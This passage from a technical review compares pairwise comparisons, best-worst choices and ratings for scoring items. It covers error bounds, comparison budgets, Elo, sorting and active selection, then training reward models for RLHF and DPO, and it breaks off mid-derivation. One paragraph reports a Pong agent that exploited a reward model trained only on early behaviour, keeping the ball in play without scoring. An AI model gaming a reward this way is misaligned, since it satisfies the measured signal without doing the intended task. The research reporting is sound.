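$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

For comparisons they prove a lower and an upper bound, which hold when n is large enough:

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \;\le\; \text{risk} \;\le\; \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}, \qquad \kappa = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\right]$$

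B is the largest distance of any score from the average. With both comparisons and ratings, the error doubles when the number of items doubles and halves when the number of answers doubles. The choice between them therefore depends on the ratio of their noise levels, not on the size of the project.

The bounds are too loose to show which ratio is low enough. If B equals σ_o, κ is 0.022, and the bounds run from about 0.00002 to about 10,000 times dσ_o²/n. A rougher calculation gives a usable threshold when the items' scores lie close together compared with the noise. A comparison records only the sign of the perceived difference. For nearly equal items, the sign keeps 2/π, or about 64%, of the information in the difference itself. Each comparison also concerns two items, while a rating concerns one. With many items, the two effects combine to give

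$$\text{error from comparisons} \approx \frac{\pi}{4}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

For the same number of answers, comparisons are then better than ratings if σ_o is less than 1.13 times σ_c. If people compared two items by silently rating both and subtracting, σ_o would be √2, or about 1.41, times σ_c, and ratings would be better. σ_o has to be about 20% lower than that before comparisons are better.

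With 20 items, 400 answers, and a rating noise of 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, the squared error from ratings is 20 × 100 / 400 = 5, so a typical score is off by 2.2 points. If people compare two items by rating each and subtracting, σ_o is 14.1 and the typical error from comparisons is 2.8 points. If direct comparison lowers σ_o to 10, the typical error falls to 2.0 points. If each comparison also takes half as long as a rating, people can make 800 comparisons in the same time, and the error falls to 1.4 points.

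Comparisons lose some of their advantage over ratings when the items differ widely. If two items lie 2σ_o apart, nearly everyone picks the same one, and a comparison gives only about a fifth as much information about the size of the gap as it would for a close pair. Ratings don't lose precision in this way. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that when people pick the best of a fixed, small number of items, the error depends on the numbers of items and answers in the same way as for pairs, with different constants.

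Shah and colleagues also checked their prediction on three of the tasks. They drew five workers at random from each group, fitted scores to their answers, rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1, and repeated this 100 times. The average squared error for city distances was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with ratings. For piano notes it was 0.444 with comparisons and 0.508 with ratings. For misspelled words, where the two error rates had been similar, ratings had the lower error, 0.350 against 0.358, but this difference is much smaller than the variation between draws. Comparisons gave the better order in all three tasks. For distances, Kendall's tau was 0.547 with comparisons and 0.085 with ratings, so the order recovered from five people's ratings barely matched the true one. One likely reason is that the method averages raw numbers, so a worker who gives larger numbers than the others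 dominates the average.

Each draw had equal numbers of workers, so the comparison groups achieved these results in less time. The theory supports running a pilot with both methods on questions with known answers, estimating the two noise levels, and then choosing one. For matters of taste, which have no known answers, a pilot can measure only disagreement.

### Time and agreement in recent studies

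More recent studies have timed individual answers and found that comparisons save between none and more than half of the time. In a small survey reported in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, rating an abstract painting took 25 seconds and comparing two took 14. For representational paintings, the times were 29 and 7.5 seconds. These figures come from five people and exclude two others who gave nearly constant answers. The five did not agree with each other more consistently when comparing than when rating.

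Minni and colleagues found that comparing image captions took almost as long as rating them. Their eight participants averaged 10.2 seconds per rating and 9.5 seconds per comparison, and three were slower at comparing captions of different images than at rating. The researchers attributed this to reading time, since a comparison involves two captions. Any two participants agreed on 95% of the comparisons between captions of different images, but most of these choices were easy because the captions differed by an average of 2.6 points on a five-point scale. Agreement was 90% for two captions of the same image, which differed by 1.2 points on average. High agreement on comparisons may therefore reflect a choice of easy pairs.

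*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes the most carefully matched test of ratings against comparisons. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting judged 150 paintings from three genres, with five experts and 50 paintings per genre. Each expert first graded every painting in their genre from 1 to 5 on five qualities, using reference paintings that illustrated the grades. After two days' rest, they compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in their genre on the same qualities.

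Even with the reference paintings, the experts used the scale differently. One gave an extreme grade (1 or 5) in 10% of ratings, and another did so in 81%. The experts' rankings agreed more when they came from comparisons (Kendall's W of 0.795, where 1 means identical rankings) than when they came from ratings (0.697). There were about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, so Zhao and colleagues also converted the ratings into outcomes for the same 612 pairs. All five experts agreed on 42% of the direct comparisons and 29% of the converted ones. Some of that gap may arise because the coarse scale gives the same grade to paintings of slightly different quality. The experts also knew the paintings better by the time they compared them.

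The better agreement took far more expert time, 108 hours in total for the comparisons against about 7 for the ratings. A single comparison was not especially slow, with medians of 21 to 28 seconds per pair against 12 to 46 seconds per painting, but there were far more comparisons than ratings. One expert's comparisons, about seven hours of work, gave a ranking that correlated at 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. Three experts' ratings took less than an hour and a half and gave a ranking that correlated at 0.910 with the ranking from all five experts' ratings. The second correlation is somewhat inflated because three experts make up more of the panel than one does. Still, ratings were probably the better choice for a fixed number of hours, although comparisons were better for a fixed number of experts. Fewer pairs might have done nearly as well, as the next section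 discusses.

In machine translation, asking judges to choose the better of two translations only slightly improved their agreement. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) compared this with the standard method, in which professional translators mark every error in one translation and a formula turns the marks into a score. The same three translators judged each text both ways. Their agreement on which translation was better, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), rose from 0.218 to 0.238 for Chinese to English and from 0.235 to 0.240 for English to German. Choosing cost about a third less than marking errors, but it produced more ties (16% to 19% of pairs, against 7%) and was worse at picking up subtle differences in quality.

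### What comparisons within a prompt leave out

The results so far concern one set of items on one scale. Developers of language models, however, usually collect comparisons between two responses to the same prompt (the text that a user enters), across thousands of prompts, to find the model that is best overall. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm can always find that model from such comparisons, no matter how many there are.

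The paper illustrates the problem with three prompts. On a medical question, model A avoids a dangerous error that model B makes, an improvement worth 100 units. On each of the other two prompts, B's response is better by 0.2 units. B wins two of the three comparisons, although A is better by 99.6 units in total.

The proof needs only two prompts. Suppose model A is better on the first prompt and model B on the second. One developer cares more about the first prompt and prefers A overall, while another cares more about the second and prefers B. Both developers give the same answer whenever they compare two responses to one prompt. A program therefore receives identical data from both, so it has to choose the same model for both and is wrong for one of them.

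The Bradley-Terry model infers the size of a gap from how often people choose each side, but this frequency shows how reliably people notice and favour a difference, which can be unrelated to how much it matters. Whitfill and Slocum argue that nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and nearly everyone prefers safe medical advice to dangerous advice. Because the choice frequencies are the same, the model fits the same gap to both. Most preference datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair of responses, so there is no frequency to observe.

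The theorem assumes that the program has no information about how much improvements on different prompts matter relative to each other. A developer who decides that a medical error counts a hundred times as much as a clumsy sentence has supplied that information, at least roughly. Comparisons could supply it too if they covered different prompts, with questions such as "Which matters more, correcting this dosage or improving the style of this letter?" Whitfill and Slocum's mathematics supports this, because they derive their numerical scores from an order of preference among whole models, including random mixtures of models. That order fixes the scores up to a common unit and a constant for each prompt. So the theorem rules out relying on comparisons within prompts, but it doesn't show that the answers must be numbers.

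Ordinary ratings wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because a rise from 3 to 4 may not be worth the same on a medical question as on a letter.

Judgements of closeness can leave a similar gap, because items' scores are on the same scale only if comparisons link the items. If people compare only altered copies of the same photograph, a threat model that sets one limit for all images also needs comparisons between copies of different photographs, or an assumption about the scale.

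### Putting a price on a preference

Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers for amounts of money, to get numbers that people can use consistently across prompts. A labeller picked the better of two responses and then stated the most they would hypothetically pay to receive it instead of the worse one. Five labellers gave about 25,000 judgements, and the researchers divided each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation to put them on a common scale. In some judgements, labellers compared the improvement with a reference improvement instead of stating it in money. The labellers reported that stating an amount added 6% to 10% to the time for each answer. On a small separate set, their answers matched about 67% of the time.

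The researchers then trained one language model on the amounts and another on the plain comparisons, and used both to predict amounts left out of the training data. The squared error was 55.92% lower for the model trained on amounts. This shows that the stated amounts were more than noise and contained information that the comparisons did not, although some advantage is unsurprising because that model was trained on the quantity it had to predict.

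Three experiments tested whether the amounts lead to better models. Each compared direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for training a language model on comparisons, with a version that fits the amounts. In the first, two models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could also state which model they preferred overall. Over 401 trials, the amounts led to the preferred model 90% of the time and the comparisons 83%. The two methods led to different models in only 48 trials, so comparisons were usually enough even in this set-up. Whitfill and Slocum ran several pilots and chose this set-up after it gave promising results, which may have inflated the difference.

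In the second experiment, a computer program replaced the labellers and supplied exact amounts. The version trained on amounts reached a 50% higher average reward than DPO, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. Real labellers are noisier, so this result is better read as a measure of how much perfect amounts would help.

The third experiment used the human data. The model trained on amounts ranked the preferred response higher in 51.6% of held-out cases, compared with 51.1% for DPO. When each case was weighted by its stated amount, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. DPO did better where the responses differed mainly in style, with 66.7% compared with 55.6%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that measures how often a model's responses beat those of GPT-4, the model trained on amounts had a win rate of 5.9% and the DPO model had 3.8%.

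These differences match the theory's prediction that more effort goes to the improvements people value most, but they are not very stable. When the researchers varied how close training kept the model to its original version, the unweighted figure for the amounts ranged from 34%, which is worse than guessing, to 65%. The weighted figure favoured the amounts at all three settings, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

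### Collecting an order and a size together

A comparison can also record how much better one item is than the other, for example as a price. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* analyzes such answers, modeling each as the true difference between two items plus noise. When the pairs are evenly spread, the error depends on the numbers of items and answers in the same way as for plain comparisons, so the gain is a constant factor. By the 2/π calculation above, one such answer is worth about 1.6 plain comparisons if the items are nearly equal and the noise is the same. If people are much noisier when they state the size of a difference, the advantage disappears.

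Another option is to collect ratings for several items on one screen. Sakaguchi and Van Durme (2018), in *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support*, call their version EASL. A person sees five items together and gives each a score, which yields five ratings and also implies ten comparisons. The program starts each item with two parameters, α and β, both equal to 1. After a score s between 0 and 1, it adds s to α and 1 − s to β. The item's estimate is the peak of the corresponding probability distribution:

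$$\frac{\alpha - 1}{\alpha + \beta - 2}$$

After scores of 0.9 and 0.7, for instance, α is 2.6, β is 1.4 and the estimate is 0.8, which is simply the average of the two scores. The benefits of EASL must therefore come from how it collects scores. People score each item in view of four others, and the program picks the items about which it is least certain and shows them with others of similar standing.

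Sakaguchi and Van Durme tested this on Mechanical Turk, where people scored 150 verbs by how common they are and placed 150 political statements on a scale from very conservative to very liberal. Two rounds of EASL ordered the verbs about as well as three separate ratings per verb. For the political statements, four rounds matched six ratings. The researchers counted answers but did not measure time, so the saving in hours could be larger or smaller.

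They also fitted scores to the implied comparisons alone. The order was good, but the scores bunched in the middle of the scale. For example, "Democrats are corrupt" had a reference score of 0 out of 100, but it scored 7 with EASL and 30 with the comparisons alone. Stretching the scale afterwards would not fix this in general, because comparisons also do not determine the overall level of the scores.

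A few trusted ratings can set the scale instead. For each quality and genre, Zhao and colleagues picked three to six paintings whose grades the experts closely agreed on. They held the scores of these anchors near their grades and let the comparisons determine the order of the rest. As a check, they fitted the scores with two different methods. The results differed by 0.16 points on average on the five-point scale, against 0.28 without anchors, while the order was almost the same either way. A handful of ratings is enough for the whole set, but the quality of the scale depends on how closely the experts agree on those few items.

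In a translation study, Song and colleagues kept the detailed error marking and changed only the display, showing translators two translations side by side instead of one. This produced the highest agreement of their three methods, with an alpha of 0.251 for Chinese to English and 0.359 for English to German. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators marked the same words in both 67.5% of the time, up from 26.8% when they saw one translation at a time. Consistency also rose between translations that were never shown together, from 26.8% to 46.9%. The translators had done the single-translation marking a year earlier, so some of the improvement may have come from experience.

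## How many comparisons are needed and which to ask

A set of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 for ten items, 4,950 for a hundred and 499,500 for a thousand. At ten seconds per comparison, one person would need about 35 working weeks to compare every pair among a thousand items. Researchers reduce this work by getting several comparisons out of one answer or by asking about only some of the pairs.

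### What one answer is worth

A ranking of nine items implies 36 pairwise comparisons, and a choice of the best five from twenty implies 75, but each gives less information than that many separate comparisons could. There are 15,504 ways to pick five items from twenty, so the choice carries at most log₂(15,504), or about 13.9 bits, while 75 separate comparisons could carry up to 75 bits. Errors in the implied pairs are also correlated, because a good item that a person overlooks loses to all five chosen items.

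The Plackett-Luce model gives a rough way to convert choices and rankings into an equivalent number of pairwise comparisons. When items have nearly equal scores, picking the best of j items gives 2(1 − 1/j) times as much information about the scores as comparing two items. A ranking of nine items is a series of such choices, so its equivalent number of comparisons is the sum of 2(1 − 1/j) over j = 9, 8, ..., 2.

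| Answer | Implied pairs | Maximum bits | Worth in separate comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best and worst of 4 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Best 5 of 20, unordered | 75 | 13.9 | 9.4 |
| Best 5 of 20, in order | 85 | 20.8 | 9.4 |
| Ranking of 9 | 36 | 18.5 | 12.3 |

The 85 comes from a formula in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019), by which an ordered choice of the best m from k items implies m(2k − m − 1)/2 pairs. Under this model, ordering the five chosen items adds almost no information, because in the clock picture all five clocks rang early and their order is mostly luck. Real people may order their favourites more carefully than the model assumes.

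Treating implied pairs as separate comparisons can also make the estimated scores wrong, however much data there is. If items A, B and C have scores 2, 1 and 0 and people are asked to pick two, they leave out B with probability 0.245 and A with probability 0.053. Only those answers imply an order between A and B, so A seems to beat B by odds of 4.6 to 1, when the true odds are 2.7 to 1. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) proposes keeping only the pairs whose winner has an exact position in the answer, and giving all pairs with the same winner equal weight. Every pair from a full ranking can be kept. An unordered choice of two or more items gives none of them an exact position, so none of its pairs can be kept and the program has to use the likelihood of the whole choice.

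Larger sets can still save money. Wilber, Kwak and Belongie (2014), in *Cost-Effective HITs for Relative Similarity Comparisons*, showed paid workers one food image beside a grid of others and asked which ones would taste most similar to it. Picking 4 of 16 implies 48 comparisons. In simulations, an implied comparison was less informative than one asked separately, partly because some images appeared far more often than others, but grids still produced a better map of similarities for the same number of screens. The researchers collected 189,519 distinct comparisons from workers for $158, and estimated that collecting them one at a time would have cost $2,628.

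But they paid the same for every screen, and workers took longer when there were more images to view or pick, so they saved less time than money. Choices also get noisier as the number of options grows, which is why *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* limits its theory to small sets. By the exchange rate above, picking 5 of 20 is worthwhile if it takes less than about nine times as long as one comparison and people choose just as carefully.

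### Best-worst choices

In best-worst scaling, a person sees a few items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. If the items are A, B, C and D, and the person picks A as best and D as worst, only the order of B and C remains unknown. An item's score is often the percentage of times people picked it as best minus the percentage of times they picked it as worst.

*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compared two ways for crowd workers to judge how positive 3,207 English words and short phrases were. In one, workers rated each term from −4 to 4. In the other, they picked the most and least positive terms from sets of four. The researchers split each method's answers into random halves and checked how well the two resulting orders agreed. With ten answers per term in each half, the correlation was 0.98 for best-worst choices and 0.95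 for ratings. Three best-worst answers per term were enough to reach 0.95, 70% fewer than with ratings. The difference was largest for positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst choices and 0.17 for ratings.

The saving is measured in answers, not time. For each term on the list, people read twelve terms to give three best-worst answers, but only ten to give ten ratings. If reading takes most of the time, there may be no saving. The gain in reliability for difficult phrases doesn't depend on this saving, because it appeared when both methods used the same number of answers.

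### Which pairs to connect

When people compare only some pairs, the error depends on how those pairs connect the items. Draw each item as a point and each compared pair as a line. The Laplacian, written L, is a matrix that records how often people compared each pair. Its use is easiest to see by imagining a pattern of errors v, with one error for each item's score:

$$v^\top L\, v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{comparisons}} (v_a - v_b)^2$$

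Here n is the number of comparisons, and a and b are the two items in each one. The right-hand side is the average squared error in the gaps that people judged. If this average is small for some large pattern of errors, the answers are little evidence against that pattern, and the fit may well contain it.

In a chain, where people compare each item only with its neighbours, small errors can add up. Across 1,000 items, an error of only 0.001 in each neighbouring gap can shift the scores by about one unit from one end to the other. In a star, where people compare every item with one central item, any two items are at most two steps apart. In a well-mixed graph, people compare each item with several others chosen at random, and short paths connect all the items.

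*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* proves that, for d items and n comparisons, the total squared error grows as d²/n, the best possible rate, for a star or a well-mixed graph, and at least as fast as d³/n for a chain. When the items are nearly equal, the Laplacian also gives approximate ratios between the errors of different layouts. With the same number of comparisons, a chain of 20 items has 7 times the squared error of a layout that covers all pairs equally, and a chain of 1,000 items has 334 times. A star has about twice the error of the all-pairs layout. A large random layout in which each item is compared with ten others has about 1.1 times the error, and for 1,000 items it uses only 5,000 of the 499,500 pairs.

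If the star's central item is much better than the rest, it wins nearly every comparison and the answers give little information about the other items, a practical drawback that the d²/n rate does not show. Two well-connected groups joined by a single pair also perform badly, with the same lower bound as the chain. This could easily happen if people compare many altered copies of one photograph with each other, do the same for another photograph, and compare only one pair across the two.

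### Random pairs with Elo updates

The simplest way to save comparisons is to draw pairs at random and stop early. Many projects then score the items with the Elo system from chess. Before each comparison, the program computes the probability that A will win from the current ratings R, and afterwards it corrects them:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}, \qquad R_A \leftarrow R_A + k\,(S_A - E_A)$$

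S is 1 if A wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if A loses, and B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. With k = 32, an item gains 16 points for beating an equally rated item and about 3 for beating one rated 400 points lower. The win probabilities are the same as in the Bradley-Terry model, with the ratings in different units.

*Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) used random pairs and Elo to divide items into two classes, such as controversial and uncontroversial. In simulations with 512 items, 1,536 comparisons were about as accurate as three votes per item, although they covered at most 1.2% of the pairs. The number of comparisons needed for a fixed accuracy grew in proportion to N log N for N items. Going from 500 to 1,000 items therefore takes about 2.2 times as many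 comparisons, although there are about four times as many possible pairs.

The same growth appeared in 1,640 answers from paid workers about 41 Twitter conversations. That test is weaker because 41 items is a narrow range and the reference scores came from the same answers as the samples. Narimanzadeh and colleagues give no proof, but *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) lists earlier proofs of N log N growth for closely related methods. Part of the reason for this growth is that random draws miss items. After 3,500 random pairs from 1,000 items, about one item will still not have appeared. Giving every item the same number of comparisons avoids this.

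Elo scores depend on the order of the answers, so Narimanzadeh and colleagues process the answers several times. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the answers at once avoids this problem. Haak and Schaer (2025), in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, found Bradley-Terry more accurate than Elo in every setting they simulated.

### Sorting with a person as the comparator

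A computer sorts a list by repeatedly comparing two items, and a person can make those comparisons. To insert an image into a sorted list of 49, the program has the person compare it with the middle image, then with the middle image of the remaining half, and so on, for at most six comparisons.

Jang, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting*, had two technicians order 50 brain scans by how badly movement had blurred them. Sorting took one technician 206 comparisons and the other 211, while comparing all pairs took 1,225. One technician also sorted 30 scans with 105 comparisons instead of 435, and 70 scans with 310 instead of 2,415. The two technicians agreed slightly better after sorting (intraclass correlation 0.77) than after comparing all pairs (0.71).

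Sorting 50 scans instead of comparing every pair reduced the number of comparisons by 83%, but one technician's total time fell by only 58%, from 25.1 to 10.6 minutes, because each comparison took 3.2 seconds instead of 1.2. Jang and colleagues suggest that people rush when they face 1,225 comparisons. The images being compared also become more similar as sorting narrows down where an image belongs, which probably makes the comparisons harder.

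This approach leaves little room to reduce the number of comparisons. Sorting 50 distinct images that start in random order takes an average of at least log₂(50!), or about 214, comparisons with two possible answers. The technicians needed slightly fewer, probably because they could also answer "no difference".

The main weakness of sorting is that it never repeats a comparison, so one wrong answer can put an image in the wrong half of the list. Sorting also gives only the order of the images, not the distances between them. If one person's answers are all consistent, the top image never loses, so no finite Bradley-Terry scores fit best. Estimating the distances would require several people to sort the same images and sometimes disagree.

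### Asking about the most informative pair

Active selection chooses each new pair using the answers so far. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the current scores give one item a probability p of winning, the answer provides p(1 − p) units of Fisher information about the gap between the two items' scores. This is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one item wins 90% of the time, so active selection favors closely matched pairs.

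*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) tested this rule in a simulation with 100 items. The first round used random pairs, and later rounds used the pairs with the highest p(1 − p). The resulting scores correlated more strongly with the true scores than those from simple scoring methods, which reached a correlation of 0.96 using all 4,950 pairs. A Bradley-Terry fit to random pairs needed more than 17,500 answers, including repeats, to do better, and the paper reports a saving of about 86%.

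That saving corresponds to a budget of 2,500 comparisons, but elsewhere the paper gives about 550 for the same method. The larger number is more plausible, because with Bradley-Terry noise of the simulated size and no ties, reaching a correlation of 0.96 takes roughly 1,800 answers even if every pair is evenly matched. Random pairs in this simulation provide about two thirds as much information as evenly matched ones, so choosing better pairs probably doesn't explain a sevenfold saving by itself.

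Active selection also makes people wait while the program processes the latest answers. *Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing* (Mikhailiuk, Wilmot and colleagues, 2020) reduces the waiting by choosing a batch of informative pairs that together connect all the items. Another option is to stop asking about items whose place is already clear. In simulations with 1,000 items, Haak and Schaer ran eight full rounds and then dropped 20% of the items from the two ends after each further round. This cut the comparisons from 12,000 to 4,759, while the rank correlation with the true order fell from 0.92 to 0.89.

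*Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains two-class classifiers on rankings and selections. Its method chooses the question, of either kind, that offers the most information for its cost. The paper tests this method on simulated annotators built from crowdsourced data about words and images.

### Half the pairs and a few ratings

Zhao and colleagues had experts compare 612 of the 1,225 pairs of Chinese paintings in each genre, and used a few ratings to anchor the scale. Comparing every pair would have taken about twice as long.

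To check that half the pairs were enough, the researchers had a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, judge all 1,225. Elo scores from 612 of its answers had a rank correlation of 0.986 with scores from the full set. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the full set includes the 612 answers, which raises the correlation, and the model's errors may differ from those of experts. The test does show that the layout left few gaps. The correlation also levelled off well before 612 pairs, so fewer might have been enough.

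The anchors also replaced comparisons between genres. Experts compared paintings only within a genre, so the comparisons alone could not place a landscape and a figure painting on one scale. Zhao and colleagues used the anchors from all genres to fit a single curve from Elo scores to grades. The common scale therefore depends on the experts having used the grades in the same way for each genre.

Each genre had about 3,000 unrated paintings. The model compared all pairs within a pool of 50 paintings, then compared each remaining painting with ten from the pool. This took about 31,000 comparisons per genre, whereas comparing every pair would have taken about 4.5 million.

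### A budget for 1,000 items

Suppose that 1,000 items have true scores spread in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 Bradley-Terry unit. In a random pair, the better item then wins about 72% of the time. Suppose also that all judges share one scale, that each comparison takes ten seconds, and that each item meets the same number of random partners, m. An average answer carries about 0.175 units of information about an item's score, so the squared error per item is roughly 1/(0.175m), or 5.7/m. The correlation between fitted and true scores is then about

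$$r \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 5.7/m}}$$

| Partners per item | Comparisons | Hours | Correlation with true scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10,000 | 28 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 25,000 | 69 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 50,000 | 139 | 0.97 |
| 999 (all pairs) | 499,500 | 1,388 | 0.997 |

For most purposes, 25,000 comparisons would be a sensible choice, covering 5% of all possible pairs. Fifty people could each answer 500 questions in about an hour and a half. If the scores need a fixed scale, five people could also each rate 20 anchor items, adding 100 ratings.

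Active selection could reduce the 25,000 comparisons to about 17,500 at best, because a comparison between evenly matched items provides 0.25 units of information instead of 0.175. The real saving would be smaller, since the program has to find which items are evenly matched. About 8,900 best-worst choices would provide similar information and would save time if each took less than 28 seconds. Sorting needs at least 8,530 comparisons on average, but it is risky here because people often pick the worse item.

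Haak and Schaer's simulations suggest that ranking lists could take much less work. Three rounds of ranking lists of ten, 300 lists in all, gave a rank correlation of 0.93. They counted each list as five comparisons, based on the amount of text a language model has to read. A person who orders ten items by comparing two at a time needs about 22 comparisons on average, so 300 lists would take about 6,600 comparisons. The simulated judges were also less noisy than the ones assumed here, choosing correctly 80% of the time when two items differed by 90 points on a 1,000-point scale.

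The number of comparisons needed depends most on how noisy we assume the answers are. If the true scores were half as far apart, reaching a correlation of 0.95 would take about 80,000 comparisons instead of 25,000. A pilot in which several people compare the same few hundred random pairs would show how often they agree, and therefore which estimate is closer to the number needed.

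## Training language models, robots and search tools on comparisons

People can compare only a small share of what a language model writes or a robot does, so developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores any output. They then train the language model or robot to produce outputs with higher scores.

### Robots and games

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used human comparisons to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. A person watched two clips of the program's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them. Answering took three to five seconds on average.

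The reward model assigns a reward r to each moment of a clip, based on what the program observes (o) and does (a). A clip's score is the sum of these rewards, and the Bradley-Terry model turns two scores into a probability:

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{\exp\sum_t r(o_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp\sum_t r(o_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp\sum_t r(o_t^2, a_t^2)}$$

Because a clip's score is the sum of the rewards at each moment, the program can infer those rewards from people's judgments of whole clips. Reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, then adjusts the policy, the network that chooses actions, to collect more reward. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so that a careless answer about an obvious pair would not distort the scores much. They trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and asked people about the clips on which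 the models disagreed most, but this selection method made the results worse on some tasks.

On eight simulated robot tasks, programs trained on 700 comparisons per task did almost as well as programs trained on the true reward. Depending on the task, people's answers were between half as efficient and equally as efficient as perfect answers computed from that reward. Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. The program improved at most of them but never got past the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of it are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, training on human comparisons worked better than training on the game's own score, because people favoured any progress towards overtaking a car.

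The method is most useful when nobody can write down a reward. The researchers trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons, which were made in less than an hour. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

The comparisons have to continue during training. When they came only at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes kept the ball in play indefinitely without trying to score. The reward model had seen only early behaviour, so it captured only part of the true reward. This experiment used computed comparisons instead of human ones, so human error can't explain the failure.

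### Ranking a language model's responses

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the method at OpenAI to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate responses written by about 40 contractors. Labellers then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt from best to worst. The team trained the reward model on these rankings, which covered about 33,000 prompts.

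The reward model reads a prompt x and a response y and computes a score r(x, y). If a labeller put response y_w above response y_l, the loss for that pair is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-[r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)]}\right)$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability of the labeller's answer. It is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 units higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 units lower.

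Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the same response could trigger eight separate updates in a single pass. The reward model overfitted after that one pass, fitting the training responses too closely and doing worse on new ones. They therefore kept all the pairs from a ranking in one batch and averaged their losses, which stopped the overfitting. This also took less computing, because the network had to process each response only once. The average gives a ranking of nine the same weight as a ranking of four, although the ranking of nine holds about three times as much information under the Plackett-Luce model.

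The labellers who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and those in a separate group agreed 77.3% of the time. Reward models trained with one group of labellers left out at a time correctly predicted 72.4% of the answers from the labellers they were trained on and 69.6% of the answers from the group left out. Disagreement among labellers limits how high the models' accuracy can be. If labellers answer independently and agree 72.6% of the time, even a perfect prediction of the majority answer would match an individual labeller only 73% to 84% of the time.

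Reinforcement learning then trained the language model to write responses with high scores. Labellers preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion parameters, they preferred it to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. Labellers who had supplied no training data had similar preferences, so the model had not just learned the quirks of its own labellers, though both groups came from the same contracting services.

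### From scores to a new model

During this last step, a penalty keeps the new model close to the original one. The program looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\text{average of } r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The reference model, π_ref, is the original model. The KL divergence, D_KL, measures how far the new model, π, has moved from it. It is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the new model's responses, and it is zero only if the two models are identical. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

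This problem has an exact solution. Moving the score inside the logarithm turns the whole expression into a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and another distribution:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The expression is therefore largest when π equals this distribution. The effect of β is easy to see with three possible responses:

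| Response | Original probability | Score | New probability, β = 1 | New probability, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

For a real language model, Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which takes too much computation. Reinforcement learning approximates the solution without computing Z(x), but it requires a separate reward model and must constantly generate new responses.

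Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, avoid both by solving the same equation for the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, and Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. The probability that people prefer y_w to y_l is then

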